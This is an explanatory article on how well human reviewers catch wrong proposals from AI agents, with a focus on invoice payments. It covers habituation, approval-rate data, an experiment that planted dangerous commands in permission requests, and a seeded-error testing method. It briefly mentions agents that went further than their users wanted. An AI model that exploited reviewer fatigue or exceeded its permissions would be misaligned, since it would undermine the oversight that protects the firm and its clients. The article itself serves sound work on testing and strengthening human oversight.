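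Reviewers can miss wrong proposals for several reasons. Wrong proposals are rare, so a careful check almost never finds one. Repeating the same decision many times makes it a habit, which psychologists call habituation. People also tend to accept an automated system's recommendations even when other evidence contradicts them, which is called automation bias. A company can't assume that its reviewers are immune to these effects, so Burugupalli and colleagues treat human review as a control that needs validation like any other part of the workflow.

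### Rare errors are easy to miss

The clearest evidence on how rarity affects detection comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) studied an artificial version of baggage screening. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect.

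The effect is worse when items are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

When targets are rare, people decide sooner that nothing is there. They report fewer real targets and also raise fewer false alarms, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of displays and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

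Some popular remedies do little, such as keeping the "approve" button inactive for five seconds to slow reviewers down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes an earlier series of experiments in which several remedies failed, including forcing people to answer more slowly. People found more of the rare targets only when they were also given bursts of frequent targets with feedback after each answer, and this also increased false alarms.

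Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried spreading the extra targets out. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in two blocks of 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one block, the researchers added 50 displays and showed the students the right answer after each. For 50 students, the extra displays were scattered among the ordinary ones and always contained a T. For the other 52, the extra displays came in a single batch halfway through, and half contained a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when the block included the extra ones, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a second experiment with two possible targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often the extra displays had contained it. Planting errors may therefore improve reviewers' attention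 as well as measure it, but mainly for errors that resemble the planted ones.

Reviewing an invoice differs from searching a picture because the reviewer compares numbers and documents, and the screen may show where the problem is. These miss rates are a good reason to test reviewers, but they don't predict how often a finance team will miss errors.

### What people do with agents' requests

The best data come from developers who use coding agents, because they see far more approval requests than most finance teams. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These high rates are unsurprising, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, which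 suggests they read plans more critically than single commands.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after fifty or more other requests.

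This is close to a direct test of whether reviewers catch wrong proposals, and the sample is large enough to put the true rate for such testers between roughly 12% and 16%. But the testers weren't protecting their own projects, so people with something to lose might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automated check. The decline over a session is consistent with habituation, but the testers who got through fifty requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

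Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same decline over months. They analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of the reviews to the last. The proposed changes didn't get smaller, and approval of code written by people fell over roughly the same period. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved during the year, approving more and commenting less was partly justified.

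*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could have both heard of more incidents and approved more. Another warning to reviewers about fraud is therefore unlikely to be enough.

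Some careless approvals are the fault of the approval process rather than the reviewer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents that work with users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files, so even careful reviewers couldn't see the effect of what they were approving.

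None of these studies isolates automation bias, which would require an experiment where people review the same proposals with and without a recommendation from the machine. Hsu and colleagues draw on older automation research to argue that people who supervise a competent system become slower, less engaged and more likely to approve by reflex. For the invoice company, the combined effect matters more than its causes, and the company can measure it directly.

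### How to run a seeded-error test

Airports have used a similar method for years, called threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the images of real passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that it is meant to show screeners threats more often, give them feedback they would otherwise lack, and measure their hit rate. At the airport they studied, screeners found 88% of the projected threats.

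For invoices, an accounting firm that runs the agent for several hundred clients is a better example than a single company because it has more proposals to review. Its reviewers decide on 100 proposals an hour, or 800 in an eight-hour day, and 18 of those are wrong.

1. Choose realistic errors. The best ones come from wrong payments the firm has made or narrowly avoided, and from mistakes the agent has made in tests. They might include two swapped digits in an account number, a second bill for one delivery and a surcharge that nobody agreed to. Two experienced colleagues then look for the errors with plenty of time. If neither can find one from the information on the screen, the screen needs fixing, and the error shouldn't count against reviewers.
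2. Set the frequency. If a fifth of all proposals are wrong during the test, reviewers will be more alert than usual and the result will be too good. Eight seeded errors a day would be 1% of the firm's proposals and would produce 50 in just over six working days. A company with 200 proposals a month would need more than two years at that rate. It can seed more often and accept a rosier result, or pool its results over a longer time.
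3. Insert the errors into normal work. They arrive through the usual queue, with ordinary reference numbers, at random times that include the last hour of the day. Reviewers should know that the firm plants errors, but not when. For each error, the tester also plants a harmless lookalike, such as a changed account number that a letter from the supplier confirms.
4. Block the effect. A separate program between the gate and the bank stops every order on the tester's list, whatever the reviewer decides. As a second protection, the wrong account numbers belong to accounts that the firm itself owns. The tester checks the block with a €1 order first, and makes sure that the planted invoices stay out of the clients' books and trigger no emails to suppliers.
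5. Score catches and false alarms. Rejecting the proposal, correcting the wrong field or asking a colleague about it all count as catches. If the reviewer rejects it for an unrelated reason, the tester records that separately. Rejecting a harmless lookalike is a false alarm.
6. Debrief. Immediately after the decision, the screen says that the proposal was a test and shows the error. Otherwise a conscientious reviewer may telephone the supplier about an invoice that doesn't exist. Later, the tester asks reviewers who missed an error what they had looked at.

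### What a catch rate of 70% means

Suppose the reviewers catch 35 of 50 seeded errors, or 70%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%. If the firm requires a catch rate of at least 60%, this result doesn't show that its reviewers meet that requirement. The interval is also too narrow if the 50 decisions aren't independent, for example because one reviewer made most of them or many of the errors were nearly identical.

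If the two colleagues from the first step found 45 of the 50 errors with plenty of time, five errors were hard to see even under good conditions. The team missed 15 in ordinary work. Better information on the screen might help reviewers catch the five hard ones, but for the other ten, the firm should look at workload and routine first.

As with escalation, the catch rate means little without the false alarms. Suppose Anna catches 70% of wrong proposals and rejects 4% of correct ones, while Ben catches 80% and rejects 20%. Ben looks better if the firm counts only catches. Signal detection theory, a standard method in perception research, separates the ability to tell right from wrong from the general willingness to object. It measures the ability as

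d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Anna's d′ is 2.3 and Ben's is 1.7, so Anna distinguishes wrong proposals from correct ones better, and Ben simply objects more often. With 782 correct proposals a day, reviewers like Ben would wrongly reject about 156 of them, against 31 for reviewers like Anna. Whether that is worth the extra catches depends on what a wrong payment costs.

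### What approval logs can and cannot show

Seeding errors takes effort, so companies like to rely on records the gate already keeps. Hsu and colleagues suggest looking at how long each approval takes and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. If a person is supposed to approve every material action but the logs show that reviewers approve proposals reflexively, they would reclassify the agent as one that handles the whole task alone and asks for help only when it needs it.

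Very short review times are the most informative entries in the log. Nobody can check a 22-digit account number against a letter in two seconds, so a reviewer who approves changed bank details that quickly hasn't checked them. The log can also show that someone approved an invoice without opening the attachment, or approved 200 in a row. Yu and colleagues recommend a second inspection after long runs of approvals by one person.

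A long review time is much weaker evidence than a short one, because the reviewer may have left the invoice open while away. In the code reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, the median time between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while the number of comments fell. They attribute the increase mainly to proposals waiting in a queue. Setting a minimum time per decision will probably lengthen reviews but won't necessarily make them more careful.

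A low rejection rate can mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer isn't paying attention. If 1% of proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and an inattentive one approves 100%. At that error rate, there is about a 5% chance that 300 proposals include no wrong ones, so a log with 300 approvals and no rejections is only weak evidence of inattention. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a company shouldn't take it as a sign that reviewers trust the agent and want fewer requests.

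A company can therefore use logs to decide where to look. If the median time per decision falls from 80 seconds to 15 over three months, the company should run a seeded-error test soon. If the catch rate hasn't changed, the reviewers may simply have become faster.

### How many proposals a reviewer can handle

At 90 seconds each, 100 proposals take two and a half hours to review. The accounting firm therefore needs 2.5 reviewers working without pause to finish them in an hour. If breaks, telephone calls and questions take up a quarter of their time, it needs 2.5 / 0.75, or about 3.3 reviewers, which means four people.

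Allowing for uneven arrivals leads to the same conclusion. If proposals arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about two minutes with three reviewers and 20 seconds with four, before allowing for breaks.

If two reviewers spend 90 seconds on each proposal, the queue should grow by 20 proposals an hour and reach 160 by the end of the day. But they may keep up by spending only 72 seconds on each. A manager who watches only the queue would then conclude that two people are enough.

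The tester can find out how much difference those 18 seconds make by measuring the catch rate at several loads, for example 20, 30, 40 and 50 proposals per reviewer per hour. The tester should run each load on several days, in random order, so that a difference between Mondays and Fridays doesn't look like an effect of workload. The share of seeded errors and their difficulty should stay the same. If errors were more common on busy days, reviewers might be more alert on those days, which would hide part of the decline in the catch rate.

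Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 errors when they review 20 proposals an hour, but 30 of 50 when they review 40 an hour. The catch rate falls by 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 36 points. The firm can be fairly confident that the heavier load lowers the catch rate, but not about by how much. It can set the limit at the highest load where reviewers have clearly met the required catch rate, and have the agent hold further proposals when the queue reaches that limit.

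The tester should also compare how reviewers perform in the first and last hours of a shift at the same load. The testers in Anthropic's experiment did worse after many requests. Hiring more people doesn't help if each still reviews for six hours without a change of task.

### Combining escalation and detection

A reviewer can only catch a wrong payment that reaches them. If the agent would make W wrong payments a day, a share E of them reaches a reviewer, and the reviewer catches a share D of those, then the number that gets through is

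W × (1 − E × D).

The escalation tests measure E, and the seeded errors measure D. For the accounting firm, W is 20.

| Wrong payments that reach a reviewer | Share the reviewer catches | Caught per day | Get through per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| 90% | 90% | 16.2 | 3.8 |
| 99% | 60% | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| 99% | 50% | 9.9 | 10.1 |

In the first row, two of the 20 wrong payments never reach a reviewer, and reviewers miss about seven of the other 18, so about nine get through. Better detection cuts that to about four. Better escalation can stop at most the two that reviewers never see, and reviewers would miss some of those too, so about eight still get through.

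The last row shows how more escalation can let more wrong payments through. To refer 99% of wrong payments, the agent will probably have to refer many more harmless ones, and the extra work may lower the reviewers' catch rate. If that rate falls from 60% to below about 55%, more wrong payments get through than before. A company that reports only how often its agent asks for help would record the change as an improvement.

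The formula also assumes that the catch rate stays the same when more cases reach the reviewer. The extra cases may be harder, because they are the ones the agent found difficult to recognize. Anthropic's experiment gives some support for this concern. Its automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's.

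### Objections to planting errors

Planted errors can look artificial, and a reviewer who recognizes tests by their appearance may catch all of them and still miss real errors. When Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 airport screeners rate 600 projected threat images, the screeners judged that 34% looked wrong or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These flaws affected 65% of images with threats among loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with threats in bags, so choosing errors carefully can reduce the problem a great deal. In the debriefing, the tester should ask whether the reviewer suspected a test before finding the error, and stop using errors that reviewers recognize as tests.

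Reviewers may also learn the pattern of seeded errors. If every seeded error involves an account number, they will check account numbers and pay less attention to amounts. This is a serious concern because the extra targets in experiments by Becker and colleagues helped mainly with targets of the same kind. The tester can change the mix of errors every month and use a few types only occasionally. The test still can't include errors that nobody has imagined, so the catch rate only measures how well reviewers catch known kinds of mistake.

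Reviewers worry most that managers will use the results to punish them. At many airports, under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must take remedial training and pass a test before they resume work. That may be reasonable for airport security, where screeners see many projected threats. In an office, a reviewer might see only ten seeded errors in a quarter. If they catch seven, the interval for their catch rate runs from 40% to 89%, which is too wide to show much about whether they are better or worse than a colleague. Punishing misses also encourages reviewers to reject anything unusual, as Ben does.

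A consultant quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* adds that people need the authority to object without penalty, because otherwise nobody will stop the system. The firm can reduce both problems by reporting results for the team and using them first to change the screen, the workload or the rules. Individual results can go to the reviewer alone, unless there are enough of them to support a conclusion.

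### More reviews, or fewer and riskier ones

When reviewers miss too much, a company can add a second reviewer or send the first one fewer proposals. If two people each catch 60% of wrong proposals independently, together they catch 1 − 0.4², or 84%. But both may miss the same difficult cases, and each may rely on the other to catch errors. Two officials missed Citigroup's $81 trillion error before the bank posted it. Becker and colleagues say the evidence on having two people search for rare targets is inconclusive. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that sensitivity was no better with planted test cases than with two people reading each image, so a company shouldn't expect seeded errors to replace a second reviewer.

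Anthropic has chosen to reduce human review in its coding agent, where an automated check now approves or blocks most actions by default. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. If each command had needed approval from both the check and a tester, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing. But these commands were clearly dangerous, which an automated check is well suited to catch. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, the check missed 17%, with an interval from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote then that the check could not simply replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it still recommends that users review important changes to production systems themselves.

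The accounting firm can calculate when reviewing fewer proposals would stop more wrong payments. Reviewers now see 800 proposals a day and stop about 11 of the 18 wrong ones, a catch rate of 60%. Suppose a filter sends them only the 200 riskiest proposals, which include 16 of the 18. Wrong proposals then make up 8% of what they see instead of about 2%, and they have four times as long for each proposal. They will stop more wrong payments than before if their catch rate rises above 67.5%, because 67.5% of 16 is the same 10.8 payments they stop now. Such a rise is plausible because reviewers have more time and errors are less rare, but only another seeded-error test can show whether it happens.

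For a busy queue, reviewing fewer, riskier proposals is probably better, as long as the company keeps full review for payments it can't recover. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to undo. A company whose reviewers see ten proposals a day has little reason to cut that number and could add a second reviewer for the largest sums.

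The filter will also make mistakes, and reviewers won't see them. The firm should send reviewers a random sample of the other 600 proposals, perhaps 20 a day. If two in 600 are wrong, reviewers would get about 400 of these proposals in a month with 20 working days, with only one or two errors among them. That is too few to measure the filter precisely, but enough to notice if it starts letting through ten times as many errors.
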